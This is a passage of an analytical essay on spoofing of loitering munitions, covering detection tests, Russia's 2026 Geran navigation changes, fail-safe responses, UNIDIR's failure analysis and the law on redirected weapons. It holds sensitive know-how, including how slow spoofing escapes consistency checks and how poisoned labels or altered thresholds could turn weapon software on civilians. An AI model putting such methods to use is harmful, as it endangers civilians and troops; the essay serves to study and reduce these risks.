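Averaging several readings lets a munition detect smaller persistent gaps. If a gap of 15 metres persists for 25 readings and their ordinary errors are independent, the expected error of the average is only 2 metres. The average gap then scores 15² / 2², or about 56, although each reading passed the check on its own. This delays detection by 25 seconds, in which the munition flies 1.25 km.

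Errors in real flights are often not independent. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey of countermeasures, notes that the gap between predicted and measured position also grows when signals are weak or reflect off nearby objects. A building that reflects a signal can affect many readings in a row, so averaging them does not remove the error. The survey also describes researchers who compared average inertial and satellite estimates on two smartphones with no spoofer present. That trial could measure false alarms, but not how often the method misses spoofing.

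Slow deception is hard to detect because each reading the filter accepts shifts its estimate slightly toward that reading. A false position that drifts gradually from the true one may therefore never produce a large gap between reading and estimate.

A failed consistency test doesn't show which source is wrong. If the satellite position jumps to 70 km from the inertial one, the satellite data is probably wrong, but a gap of a kilometre late in the flight could be an error in either. A landmark that the camera recognises can show which position is wrong, provided the camera's search did not start from the doubtful position.

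### Russia's changes to the Geran in 2026

On 5 October 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, disclosed that two of Russia's attack drones, the jet-powered Geran-4 and a new version of the Geran-5, match camera images to stored pictures of the terrain. NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* reports that the upgraded Geran-4 uses this system, called Susanin, alongside satellite and inertial navigation. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said smaller Russian drones had already used similar technology.

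The other addition was a magnetometer. Ukrainian intelligence says the sensor reduces gyroscope drift, Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine finds US-made navigation sensor inside Russia's new jet-powered drone*. However, researchers at a Ukrainian defence ministry institute told Laichter (2026), in *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*, that they were still investigating the sensor's purpose and whether Russia might use it at scale. Militarnyi's *New MOKH Module for Autonomous Navigation Appears in Geran Drones* (2026) dates the first finds of the MOKH module to late summer.

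*Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) reports an adviser's statement that Russia is also studying how to steer drones by the Earth's magnetic field. An adviser had warned in October that Ukraine might have to reconsider lighting on roads and highways if camera-guided drones attacked in large numbers at night. Civilians already put up with false positions on their phones, and this defence would take away street lighting too.

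Ukraine has published interception figures, but they do not isolate the effect of the new navigation. *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones in October and Ukraine destroyed 4,859, or 75%. Ukraine stopped 66% of the jet-powered drones and 89% of the others. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) gives rates of 77% for jet-powered drones and 91% for others during a week in late November.

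Speed is the likelier reason for most of the difference. Both models on which HUR found image matching are jets, so any effect of navigation is hard to separate from that of speed. The timing also points to speed. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) shows the gap between launches and interceptions widening from June, when Russia launched about 350 jet drones, followed by 1,500 in July. Navigation might have contributed later, but the decline began before Ukraine reported the new equipment.

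Interception rates are also a poor measure of navigation, since a drone on the right course can be shot down as easily as one that has strayed. A better measure would be the share of surviving drones that went astray, with and without the new equipment, on the same nights. CSIS cites an Air Force official's claim from early 2026 that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks. Nobody has published a comparable figure for drones with image matching.

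Ukraine may not have long to collect one. The researchers told Laichter that they usually need four to six months to develop an effective countermeasure, while Russia can make further changes after two or three.

### Choosing a safe response

A weapon that detects false data still needs a way to respond. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) finds that most off-the-shelf commercial drones respond to the loss of GPS in a fixed way, by hovering or returning home. Neither response works well for a munition, because most loitering munitions have fixed wings and cannot hover, and a munition that returns home brings a warhead back to its crew.

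Suppose the imaginary munition is 60 km from its launcher when its satellite position jumps by 70 km and its software rejects the reading. The munition then has five main options.

**Continuing on inertial navigation** keeps the mission going and prevents the false signal from having any further influence. But by the time the munition reaches the target area, its position error has grown to 2 km. If it dives at coordinates, it hits whatever is 2 km short of the target. If it searches, it covers 96 to 100 km instead of 98 to 102, so it could attack the friendly vehicles at 97 km that spoofing endangered in the earlier example.

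**Asking an operator** brings in someone who may know where friendly forces and civilians are. It requires a working radio link, which the adversary may also be jamming. The munition flies 1.5 km during a 30-second exchange. If the operator's map shows the position the munition reported, the operator sees the same false data. Video of the ground is a better basis for a decision, if the operator can recognise the place. The munition also needs a rule for what to do when nobody answers.

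**Disarming** prevents the warhead from going off as designed, but the aircraft still has to come down. A 20 kg munition at 50 metres per second has as much kinetic energy as a one-tonne car at about 25 km/h, enough to kill someone. Disarming also lets an adversary defeat the weapon just by creating doubt, and false alarms would defeat it without any adversary. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a munition that disarmed at the first rejected reading would almost never complete a 2,000-second flight. If it waited for three rejections in a row and the errors were independent, false alarms would stop only about one flight in 500.

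An immediate **landing** limits how far the munition can stray, but the munition may be unable to detect what is underneath it, and the nearest flat surface may be a road or a roof. Landing also leaves explosives on the ground for civilians to find, as happened in Finland in March 2026, or for the adversary to recover and study. Disarming the munition first reduces the danger but does not make the explosives harmless.

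**Returning home** is the most dangerous response if the position or the stored home point is false. Software may begin a return for another reason, such as a lost radio link, without detecting any error in the munition's position. The munition then flies until its reported position matches the stored home point. The table shows where it goes if it turns back at 60 km with enough fuel for the journey.

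| What is false | What the munition does | Where it comes down |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Flies 60 km west | At the launcher |
| Position reads 70 km too far east | Flies 130 km west | 70 km behind the launcher |
| Position reads 20 km too far west | Flies 40 km west | 20 km in front of the launcher |
| Home stored 5 km too far east | Flies 55 km west | 5 km in front of the launcher |
| Position always reads 130 km | Keeps flying west | Wherever its fuel runs out, if the false signal lasts |

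In the second case, the munition flies over its own launcher and comes down deep in its own side's territory. In the fourth, someone spoofed the receiver before launch, so the munition recorded a false home point, which genuine signals on the return flight cannot correct. Even a correct home point may be out of date, because the crew may have moved and other people may have arrived during the 40-minute flight out and back.

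A munition that returns on inertial sensors alone avoids the false signal, but with the errors assumed here it would miss the launcher by more than a kilometre. A safer design would send a disarmed munition to an empty recovery area and require it to confirm that area using a source other than the suspect satellite data.

The crew can choose such areas before launch, when they have time to check who lives there, and the software can then consider only those larger than the uncertainty in the munition's position. For example, if an empty area 4 km across is centred 65 km from the launcher, the munition can reach its centre in 100 seconds with an inertial error of about 850 metres, which leaves more than a kilometre to spare. The same area centred at 100 km would be a poor choice, because the error would be 2 km and the munition could come down at the area's edge.

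## The kinds of failure, and UNIDIR's analysis of them

An empty recovery area reduces the harm from an error in a munition's position, though it doesn't correct the error. The harm a failure does depends largely on what is on the ground, so it helps to sort failures by result as well as by cause. Results are also easier to list in advance, because a crew that can't predict every way its weapon might fail can still work out where it might come down and who is there.

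### Five results

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) distinguishes failures from accidents. A failure is any loss of intended function, and UNIDIR lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among its causes, along with coding errors and human mistakes. An accident is a failure that harms people nobody meant to harm, or harms people at the wrong time or place. For example, a munition that lands in an empty marsh has failed without causing an accident.

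The same fault can have either outcome. Suppose the imaginary munition's crew sets it to dive at coordinates 100 km to the east. Open fields lie at 105 km, a village at 98 km and friendly vehicles at 97 km. A false signal adds a constant offset to the munition's reported position.

| Offset | Where the munition dives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −5 km | 105 km, the fields | Harmless loss |
| +2 km | 98 km, the village | Strike on an unintended place |
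| +3 km | 97 km, the friendly vehicles | Strike on its own side |

The munition behaves the same way in all three cases. An adversary who doesn't know the target's exact coordinates could not predict which result the signal would produce. The publicly known incidents from Ukraine and the Baltic are mostly losses in open country or strikes on unintended places, and none is a confirmed strike on a launch site.

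A fourth result is an undetected error that passes to other systems. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Holland Michel gives the example of a reconnaissance drone that is misled by spoofing or bad data and wrongly reports that an area is unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers who act on the report have no particular reason to doubt it and may have no time to check it in a fast-moving fight.

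Coordinates can spread an error in the same way. If a scouting drone's position is wrong by 500 metres when it reports a vehicle, and crews load the reported coordinates into ten munitions, all ten will strike 500 metres from the vehicle. The munitions' own navigation is accurate, so the consistency tests from the previous section would not detect the error. The scout returns apparently undamaged and could repeat the error on its next flight.

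The fifth result is that many weapons fail at once because they share a weakness. This failure can take any of the other forms, but on a much larger scale.

### One flaw in a hundred weapons

Suppose a military has 100 munitions, and each has a 2% chance of failing, independently of the others. On average, two will fail. The chance that ten or more fail is about 3 in 100,000, and the chance that all of them fail is negligible.

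Now suppose that the munitions are individually reliable but run the same software, and an adversary has a 2% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in it. The average is still two failures per 100 munitions, but there is a 2% chance that all of them fail. Ten or more failures are now almost 600 times as likely.

The military could instead buy four different versions of the software and install each in 25 munitions. If each version has an independent 2% risk, the average stays the same again.

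| | Average number of failures | Chance of ten or more | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 2 | About 3 in 100,000 | Practically zero |
| One shared flaw | 2 | 2 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
| Four versions, 25 munitions each | 2 | About 8 in 100 | About 1 in 6 million |

Using several versions almost removes the risk of total failure, but it makes the loss of at least a quarter of the munitions four times as likely. The average failure rate does not show either effect. Trials might not show them either, because every munition would pass if nobody exploited the flaw during testing.

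In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for UNIDIR, Kerstin Vignard warned that every weapon of a class may contain the same software flaw, and that the flaw might go unnoticed for longer in autonomous weapons because their operators have less contact with them. Using different software in different weapons reduces this risk, but it makes the weapons harder to operate together, and they may interact in unexpected ways.

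The calculation treats the shared flaw as all or nothing, which is the extreme case. An adversary might reach only some of the munitions, and the military might correct the flaw after the first losses. On the other hand, the four versions may not be independent. Vignard points out that commercial parts can introduce errors or deliberate backdoors, and four suppliers may all buy the same part. All four versions might also rely on the same open satellite signals, in which case one spoofer could affect them all without finding any flaw in the software.

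### Accidents in complex systems

UNIDIR's 2016 paper was mainly about accidents and treated adversaries as one cause among several. It drew on "normal accidents" theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. The theory holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, meaning that parts affect one another in ways the operators cannot see, and tightly coupled, meaning that there is no slack between parts, so trouble in one immediately affects the next. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant worked.

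A rival school, high reliability theory, holds that good organisation can prevent accidents even with very dangerous technology. Aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers, for example, have fewer accidents than one would expect, and they worry constantly about small errors. UNIDIR doubted that their methods would be enough for weapons that operate largely out of human sight, because a crew cannot correct a small error it never learns about.

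The paper's most surprising claim is that redundancy (backup parts or extra checks) can itself cause accidents. Each addition gives the system more parts that can fail or interact, and a backup may encourage people to take greater risks. The helicopter in the Texas spoofing test is a small example of such an interaction, because its software let false satellite data outweigh its altimeter. The risk of such interactions justifies examining how a weapon's sensors affect one another, but it does not justify limiting the weapon to one sensor.

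UNIDIR was also sceptical of relying on an operator as the backup. Automation can increase operators' workload and reduce their understanding of the situation, and people tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Safety also competes with other military aims. A commander might choose radio silence to help surprise the enemy, even though a link would let the crew notice a fault and stop the weapon. Predictable weapons are easier to supervise, but a commander would not want one so predictable that the enemy could easily counter it.

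UNIDIR was also concerned about testing. By 2016 Google's self-driving cars had covered more than two million kilometres on real roads, and the company said they needed considerably more testing before production. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine equivalent testing for weapons that choose their own targets. The imaginary munition would need 20,000 flights of 100 km to cover the same distance, and each live strike would use up a munition.

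The theory fits some loitering munitions better than others. A cheap drone flying to fixed coordinates has little in common with a nuclear plant, because it has few interacting parts and its single warhead limits the damage it can do. A network in which scouts, planning software and dozens of munitions exchange data within seconds would be a closer match. UNIDIR was inconsistent about how many autonomous weapons the theory would fit. It predicted in one place that they would be both complex and tightly coupled, and in another that at least some of them would be, or would belong to larger systems that are.

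### A weapon turned on those who deployed it

In the 2017 paper, adversaries became the main concern. Diplomats were discussing autonomous weapons in one UN forum and cyber operations in another, and almost nobody took part in both. Vignard argued that both groups should consider how autonomous weapons and cyber operations affect each other, because code controls autonomous weapons and adversaries can attack it.

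To describe how an enemy could exploit such a weapon, Vignard quoted *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, which Paul Scharre wrote in 2016 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre named hacking, spoofing and "behavioral hacking", which means exploiting a system's predictable behaviour. He added that all computers can in principle be hacked, but that greater complexity can make weaknesses harder to find and correct.

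Behavioural hacking exploits a munition's predictable behaviour and does not require false data. Suppose a munition always starts searching at the western edge of its area and attacks the first armoured vehicle it finds. An enemy who has noticed this can leave an old, empty armoured vehicle at that edge. The munition's position data is correct and its software correctly recognises the vehicle, so checking the inputs for false data would not stop the munition from being wasted.

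Scharre also warned of a "flash war", in which autonomous systems on opposing sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. In 2016, after Scharre had presented the idea at one of its meetings, UNIDIR listed such interactions among the possible causes of failure. Vignard gave the example of two online booksellers whose pricing programs, both working as designed, reacted to each other until a textbook that normally sold for less than $40 cost more than $23 million. Vignard thought that weapons from different suppliers within one military might react to each other in a similar way and cause friendly fire, and that an enemy might trigger such reactions deliberately.

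In the best-known scenario in Vignard's paper, an adversary subverts an autonomous weapon to attack civilians or critical infrastructure, or turns it against the forces that deployed it or their allies. Vignard expected this to cause a "debilitating loss of trust" in autonomous systems as well as destruction. The military might have to ground the whole class of weapon while it investigated whether the cause was a malfunction, a human error or an attack. An adversary could therefore take many munitions out of use by subverting one.

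Vignard presented this as a hypothetical and did not estimate how likely it was. Much depends on the method of attack, because falsified positions would have to bring the weapon down on its own forces, while a false command could simply give it new coordinates. The prediction about grounding is also uncertain. Ukrainian drones were still flying in May and October 2026, after the March crashes in friendly neighbouring countries, but a military might react differently after its own weapon killed its own soldiers.

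Vignard was especially worried about weapons that loiter for a long time without contact. The longer a weapon stays out, the more time an adversary has to find and exploit a weakness unnoticed. If its owners learn of the weakness first, they may be unable to correct it remotely, recall the weapon or shut it down safely. Vignard cited an estimate that software flaws of this kind last ten months on average before somebody discovers and fixes them.

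Most loitering munitions are in the air too briefly for this to be the main danger. The imaginary munition flies for 33 minutes, and an adversary is unlikely to discover an unknown flaw in that time. The adversary has much longer to study wreckage from earlier flights. If ten months is typical, a flaw could outlast several of Russia's drone updates, which come every two or three months, unless one of them happened to remove it. Long loitering is more useful to an adversary for exploiting a weakness it already knows. Slow spoofing, for instance, moves a munition farther the longer it stays within range of the signal.

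Operators may also become worse at noticing enemy interference. A learning system sometimes behaves in an unexpected way that turns out well, as when DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move in 2016 that experts thought no human would have played. Vignard argued that operators who get used to such surprises no longer see odd behaviour as a sign that an enemy has interfered.

### Errors in the data

UNIDIR's 2019 primer on data, by Kostopoulos, examined where such interference could enter. It divided the life of data into creation, collection, organisation and use, with people or machines involved at each stage. In one example, an attacker alters the labels in a set of images so that software recognises ambulances and hospitals as valid military targets. In another, an attacker changes the heat level at which a weapon responds.

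The heat example requires no change to a learned model. Suppose a munition attacks vehicle-sized objects that are at least 40 degrees warmer than the ground, a level that only heavy engines reach. If someone lowers the threshold to 10 degrees, it may also attack delivery vans and tractors. The sensor would still measure temperature correctly, so its readings would not reveal the change.

The primer also warned that defence contractors and military research organisations would be attractive targets because they develop the algorithmic tools that militaries use. Even an intruder who only copies the data learns how the weapon is likely to react to a given input, which would help with behavioural hacking and with deciding which data to attack later.

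People can introduce errors without any attack. Kostopoulos describes an analyst who learns that certain aircraft manoeuvres are a form of deception and labels every such manoeuvre as deceptive, although some are innocent. Software trained on those labels would repeat the mistake.

*Known Unknowns*, Arthur Holland Michel's 2021 report, brought malicious and accidental errors into a single argument. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises that report along with UNIDIR's other research, and lists four common problems with data. The imaginary munition could meet any of them. Its data would be incomplete if cloud hid half the search area, low in quality if vibration blurred the picture, and false if someone spoofed its position. The fourth problem is a mismatch between development and use, as when developers train the software on summer pictures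 and a crew uses it in snow.

Only false data necessarily involves deception, but an adversary can cause the other problems too, for example by using smoke to make the data incomplete. Accidental failures can look much the same as deliberate ones. Popular Science reported that a military sensor company demonstrated software in October 2020 that was meant to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and the software marked a person in a car park and a tree as identical targets.

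UNIDIR's abstract, press release and later summary of *Known Unknowns* are about autonomous systems in general. None of them mentions loitering munitions or a weapon that strikes its launcher. UNIDIR's scenario of a weapon turned on its users comes from Vignard's 2017 paper.

Holland Michel presented the argument on 10 August 2021 at an event held alongside the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and UNIDIR has since returned to parts of it. UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023) separates safety risks, which come from an AI system's own limitations, from security risks, which come from intentional attacks. The distinction helps decide who should respond, but a spoofed munition involves both kinds of risk, because the attack is intentional and succeeds because the receiver cannot tell who sent the signal.

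A UNIDIR primer describes synthetic data, which developers create to resemble real data, as a possible remedy when real data is scarce, poor or not diverse enough. UNIDIR (2024) adds that collection costs, legal limits and a lack of real examples in some fields can hold back development. Developers could use synthetic pictures to show a munition's software thousands of vehicles in fog or snow. The pictures would help less with conditions the developers had not thought of, which an adversary will look for.

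UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) covers military AI as a whole and recommends a ten-step road map for international, regional and national action. It credits recent diplomatic initiatives with moving the debate beyond autonomous weapons. The wider scope matters because errors can pass from one system to another, as when planning software supplies a false target to a weapon.

### The 2021 argument, step by step

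The argument of *Known Unknowns* has three premises and a conclusion.

1. To perform as intended, an autonomous weapon needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used.
2. War often prevents the weapon from collecting such data.
3. Testing cannot cover every case that may arise.
4. Some failures are therefore certain to occur, but nobody can foresee what form they will take.

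**The data a weapon needs** depends on its task. A munition that dives at coordinates needs an accurate position but not a clear view of the target. One that searches for vehicles with a camera can tolerate a position error of a few hundred metres if the vehicle is still in view, but it needs clear and familiar images. Weapons also tolerate some error in everything they measure. The premise that weapons need accurate data is therefore true only if "accurate" means accurate enough for the task, rather than free of error.

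Whether war prevents the collection of good data is partly an empirical question. In the abstract, Holland Michel claims only that conflict poses "a wide range of obstacles" to it. Many drones in Ukraine do reach their targets, so the obstacles are not always decisive. But the false positions broadcast over Kyiv and the Baltic leave little doubt that they are real, and the argument depends only on the data being bad some of the time.

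The evidence is more mixed for images than for satellite positions. RAND found that attacks that hide objects are less dangerous than academic research suggested. It also reported that combining data from different kinds of sensor can reduce the risk further. If a decoy fools a camera 10% of the time and a heat sensor 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will fool both only 1% of the time. But a heated decoy may fool both. If that happens 5% of the time, a munition that requires both sensors to agree will still be wrong 5% of the time.

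**The limits of testing** follow from the number of possible combinations of conditions. If ten conditions affect the munition, such as light, rain, terrain and the strength of interference, and each has five possible levels, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 9.8 million, combinations. At one simulated flight per minute, day and night, testing them all would take more than 18 years. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), engineers who work on high-stakes autonomous systems, also say that it is hard to plan for every case a system will meet in use.

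Testers don't need to try every combination, though, because many are nearly alike. A few dozen well-chosen flights can include every pair of conditions at least once. Those flights would find a fault caused by rain and darkness together, but they could easily miss one that also required a certain terrain and a certain kind of false signal.

Some failures that nobody foresaw were foreseeable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that militaries may put tools from civilian AI research into weapons without rigorous validation. If a military skips a winter trial and its munitions then fail in snow, the trial would probably have revealed the problem. Spazian and colleagues conclude that current methods for testing complex autonomous systems need a significant overhaul, which implies that better methods could catch some of today's unforeseen failures.

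The conclusion makes two claims, which an example can help separate. Suppose 100 different rare conditions can each make the munition fail, and each arises in one flight in 10,000. Together they cause failures in about 1% of flights. A single flight will probably succeed, but the chance of at least one failure in 500 flights is more than 99%. For a country that launches thousands of drones a month, as Russia does, failure is inevitable in the ordinary sense of the word.

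A thousand test flights would reveal about ten of the 100 conditions. If engineers corrected all ten, about 90 would remain, and roughly nine flights in every 1,000 would still fail. The engineers could estimate this rate because nearly every kind of failure in the tests would have occurred only once, a sign that many other kinds have not yet appeared. The remaining failures would be a "known unknown" because the engineers would know roughly how often the munition would fail, but not how.

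Each rare condition occurs naturally once in 10,000 flights, but an adversary who discovers one of the remaining 90 and can create it at will may produce it on every flight within reach. The failure rate in peacetime tests would then be a poor guide to the rate in war, so the argument is stronger for deliberate interference than for accidents.

Even so, "unforeseeable" describes the details of a failure better than its general kind. UNIDIR lists false data as a common problem, so a crew can expect spoofing without knowing which signal it will meet. The crew can also foresee some limits on the result. A munition with fuel for 110 km cannot strike anything 150 km away, whatever goes wrong with its software. Spazian and colleagues see a paradox for legal responsibility, because people can expect an autonomous weapon to fail but may be unable to anticipate the specific failure that causes harm.

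### Older weapons, narrow use and the radio link

One objection is that these failures are not unique to autonomous weapons. Guided missiles have flown to wrong coordinates and chased decoys for decades. Vignard reports that after a 2014 review, Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, found that nearly all the US systems tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack. In a 2021 UNIDIR press release, Holland Michel accepted that all complex weapons fail, but said autonomous systems are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

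The claim that autonomous munitions fail in unique ways is hard to defend. UNIDIR's 2016 paper based its argument that accidents are inevitable on examples from reactors, space shuttles and an oil rig, not autonomous weapons. A one-way attack drone that dives at preset coordinates also fails under spoofing in much the same way as an older missile that relies on satellite navigation.

The word "wide" is easier to defend when a weapon searches for its own target, because the weapon has many more chances to be wrong, in more varied surroundings. A pilot who locks a missile onto one vehicle has to be right about one object. Suppose a loitering munition examines 200 objects during its search and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking each one for its target. If no real target appears, the chance that it attacks something else is about 18%, compared with 0.1% for a single object at the same error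 rate.

Another objection is that militaries can keep the risk small by limiting how they use these weapons. According to the University of Southern Denmark, a human operator authorises strikes by most existing loitering munitions, although the software may designate the targets. Searching an area 2 km across instead of 4 km also reduces the risk, because it cuts the area, and probably the number of objects, to a quarter. With 50 objects instead of 200, the risk of a false match falls from 18% to about 5%.

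Spazian and colleagues largely accept this. They think weapons that perform every step of a mission autonomously are probably not feasible, desirable or lawful, but that autonomy limited to certain tasks and conditions could be feasible and lawful. Their view of feasibility now looks too pessimistic. The Harpy has long been able to find and attack radars without an operator choosing each one, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite reports that Russia's Lancet, which is widely used in Ukraine, can select targets with AI. The Harpy also supports the case for narrow use, since it looks for only one kind of target.

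But the limits on a weapon's use also depend on data. Spoofing can move even a small search area onto ground that the crew never approved. Requiring an operator's approval helps less when the operator is inattentive. An operator who catches nine out of ten false matches would reduce the 18% risk to about 2%, while one who is tired or hurried and catches only half would leave it near 10%.

The last objection is that autonomy makes a weapon safer from interference by removing the radio link, which an adversary could jam or use to send false commands. Vignard notes that some people want more autonomous weapons for this reason. Aviram expects the link to become optional for camera-guided munitions once reliable automatic target recognition is cheap enough.

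A hypothetical example shows the trade-off in giving munitions a link to their operators. A military launches 100 munitions with a link, and jamming stops 30 of them, which disarm and fall in open country. Of the other 70, 5% pick the wrong object, but operators call off four out of five of those attacks. On average, about 66 strikes are correct and fewer than one is wrong. Without a link, all 100 munitions carry on. If the same 5% pick the wrong object and nobody can intervene, 95 strikes are correct and five are wrong.

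Removing the link turns many harmless losses into successful strikes, but it also leads to about four more strikes on something unintended. Most commanders would probably accept this in an area with no civilians or friendly troops, though they might not near a village or a front line.

The comparison leaves out the information the crew receives over the link. If a munition sends back video, the military has a record of what was in view before the munition destroyed itself. Without that record, the military may know only that five munitions hit the wrong targets. It could not easily tell whether they failed for five unrelated reasons or because of one flaw shared by every munition still in storage.

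## Who answers for a redirected weapon, and what arms control requires

A military without a record of why a munition went off course may be unable to show who is responsible for the harm. When an adversary has falsified a munition's position data, two states have influenced where it landed, because one launched it and the other changed its course. No international court appears to have decided such a case, so lawyers have to apply rules written for other situations.

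Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. *Distinction* requires armed forces to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. *Precaution* requires all feasible steps to avoid or reduce that harm.

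### The state that launched the munition

Suppose state A launches the imaginary munition at state B's armoured vehicle, 100 km to the east, and B transmits false satellite signals. In one case, an offset of +2 km brings the munition down at 98 km, where it kills civilians in a village in B's territory. In another, an offset of −20 km carries it to 120 km, where it kills civilians in a town in state C, which has no part in the war.

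If spoofing diverts a munition aimed at a lawful target, the miss does not by itself breach the rule of distinction. But Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military target. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over rocket attacks on Zagreb, partly because the rockets could not hit specific targets at the range from which his forces fired them. By the same reasoning, munitions that are accurate in peacetime could become unlawful to use near a city where spoofing sends most of them astray, though the law does not specify what percentage would have to miss.

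What precaution requires of A depends on what other weapons A could have used. Suppose B's signals divert 20% of munitions that rely on satellite navigation alone, and one in twenty of those diverted hits an inhabited place, killing four civilians on average. The expected toll is then four civilian deaths per 100 launches. If A also has munitions that check their position with a camera, and B diverts only 2% of those, the expected toll falls to 0.4 deaths per 100 launches. A commander who could do the job with either type should choose the munitions with cameras.

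Proportionality depends on the harm a commander should have expected, whoever else contributes to it, and the Protocol provides that one side's violations do not release the other from its duties toward civilians. A would therefore have a weak case if it argued that B's act should not count against it because B moved the munition. The case would have been stronger in 2012, when a university team had only just shown that it could mislead a drone in flight. A commander launching toward Kyiv or the Gulf of Finland in 2026 should expect spoofing.

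A must also cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the munition is heading for civilians. If the munition has no radio link, A cannot cancel the attack after launch, so A's legal position depends almost entirely on what its crew checked beforehand.

### The state that sent the false signal

The case for treating B's act as pure defence is that A created the danger and B merely tried to avoid it. A state that shoots down a drone also can't choose where the wreckage lands, and nobody calls the shootdown an attack on the people underneath. If B had to predict every impact point before switching on a transmitter, it would often have to let the munition hit.

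But the act can be an attack even if it is defensive, because Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". The more important question is whether a radio signal can be an act of violence. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by international lawyers of how the law applies to cyber operations, counts an operation as an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure people or damage objects. If the same test applies to spoofing, a signal that steers a live warhead to a chosen place is an attack, much as if B had captured the munition and fired it.

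The definition fits less well when the munition falls on B's own village, since that is hardly violence against A. Even so, Article 58 requires B to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations, and human rights law continues to protect B's population.

On an intermediate view, spoofing is a military operation but not an attack. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, a broader category than attacks. B would not need to assess each intercepted munition, but it would have to design its defences with civilians in mind. For instance, if a village lies in front of its vehicles and fields lie beyond them, B should prefer false positions that make munitions overshoot.

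The best description depends on how much B controls and what it can foresee.

| What B does | What B can foresee | Control over the end point | Best description | B's main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts one false position over a city | Munitions will miss, often over open land | Almost none | Defensive operation | Constant care; protection of its own civilians |
| Repeatedly pushes munitions toward C's border | Some will come down in C | Rough direction only | Disputed, but closer to an attack if B expects people to be hit | Constant care; probably distinction and proportionality as well |
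| Brings a munition down at a point it has chosen | The place and who is there | Nearly complete | Attack | Distinction, proportionality and precaution in full |

Most publicly known spoofing belongs in the first row, and the dispute over the Baltic incidents is largely about whether Russia belongs in the second. B can also move from one row to another without changing its equipment, because B may not expect the first munition to drift into C but should expect it by the tenth.

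If B redirects the weapon to A's launcher, B is attacking a lawful target and only has to consider civilians nearby. If B knowingly redirects it to the village or the town in C, B has directed an attack at civilians, and the fact that A built the warhead is no defence.

The case is harder when B moves the danger from a crowded place to a less crowded one. In 1944 British intelligence used double agents to send Germany false reports of where its V-1 flying bombs were landing, so that the Germans would shorten the range and more bombs would fall outside central London. Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, objected to a government deciding which of its citizens would be in danger. The modern proportionality rule doesn't fit this choice neatly, because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage, not against other civilian harm. A duty of constant care fits better,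 since it would favour the less crowded place.

### When the dead are in a third state

C's civilians have the same protection as B's, and C can also complain that a foreign weapon entered its territory. A may reply that it couldn't prevent this. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the standard articles on state responsibility in 2001, accepts such an excuse when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it impossible for a state to comply. Its commentary gives the example of an aircraft that a storm forces into another country's airspace.

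Spoofing that happens every night is harder to treat as an unforeseeable event, such as a storm. The excuse also fails if the state helped cause the situation or accepted the risk. A would therefore have a reasonable case if its munition came down in C while bound for a target hundreds of kilometres from C, but a poor one if it had planned a route along C's border through known interference.

C could also make a claim against B. Each state answers for its own breach, and C may pursue both, provided it does not recover more than its loss. C would have to prove what B did, and B holds most of the evidence. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters killed British sailors. Nobody could prove who had laid the mines, but the court inferred from the circumstances that Albania must have known about them and held it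 responsible for giving no warning. C might likewise argue that after many such flights B must have known where its signals were sending munitions. That inference would be very weak after a single crash.

Governments sometimes pay compensation without settling who is legally responsible. In 1996 the United States agreed to compensate the families of those killed when one of its warships shot down Iran Air Flight 655, but did not accept legal liability. A state whose weapon was redirected could do the same for the victims while continuing to blame whoever redirected it.

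Prosecuting a person is harder than holding a state responsible, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If B deceives a crew's munition, the crew has usually committed no crime unless it knew the munition was likely to hit civilians. An officer from B who knowingly steered the munition into the village may have committed one. Civilians can die without anyone being guilty of a crime.

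### Ruse and perfidy

Deceiving an enemy is generally lawful. Article 37 of the Protocol permits *ruses*, acts meant to mislead an adversary without breaking the rules of armed conflict, and gives camouflage, decoys and misinformation as examples. Spoofing a munition's position is usually a ruse because the munition's user relies on the false signal for navigation, and satellite signals have no protected status in law. International radio rules prohibit false signals, but states keep their freedom over military radio installations under the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union.

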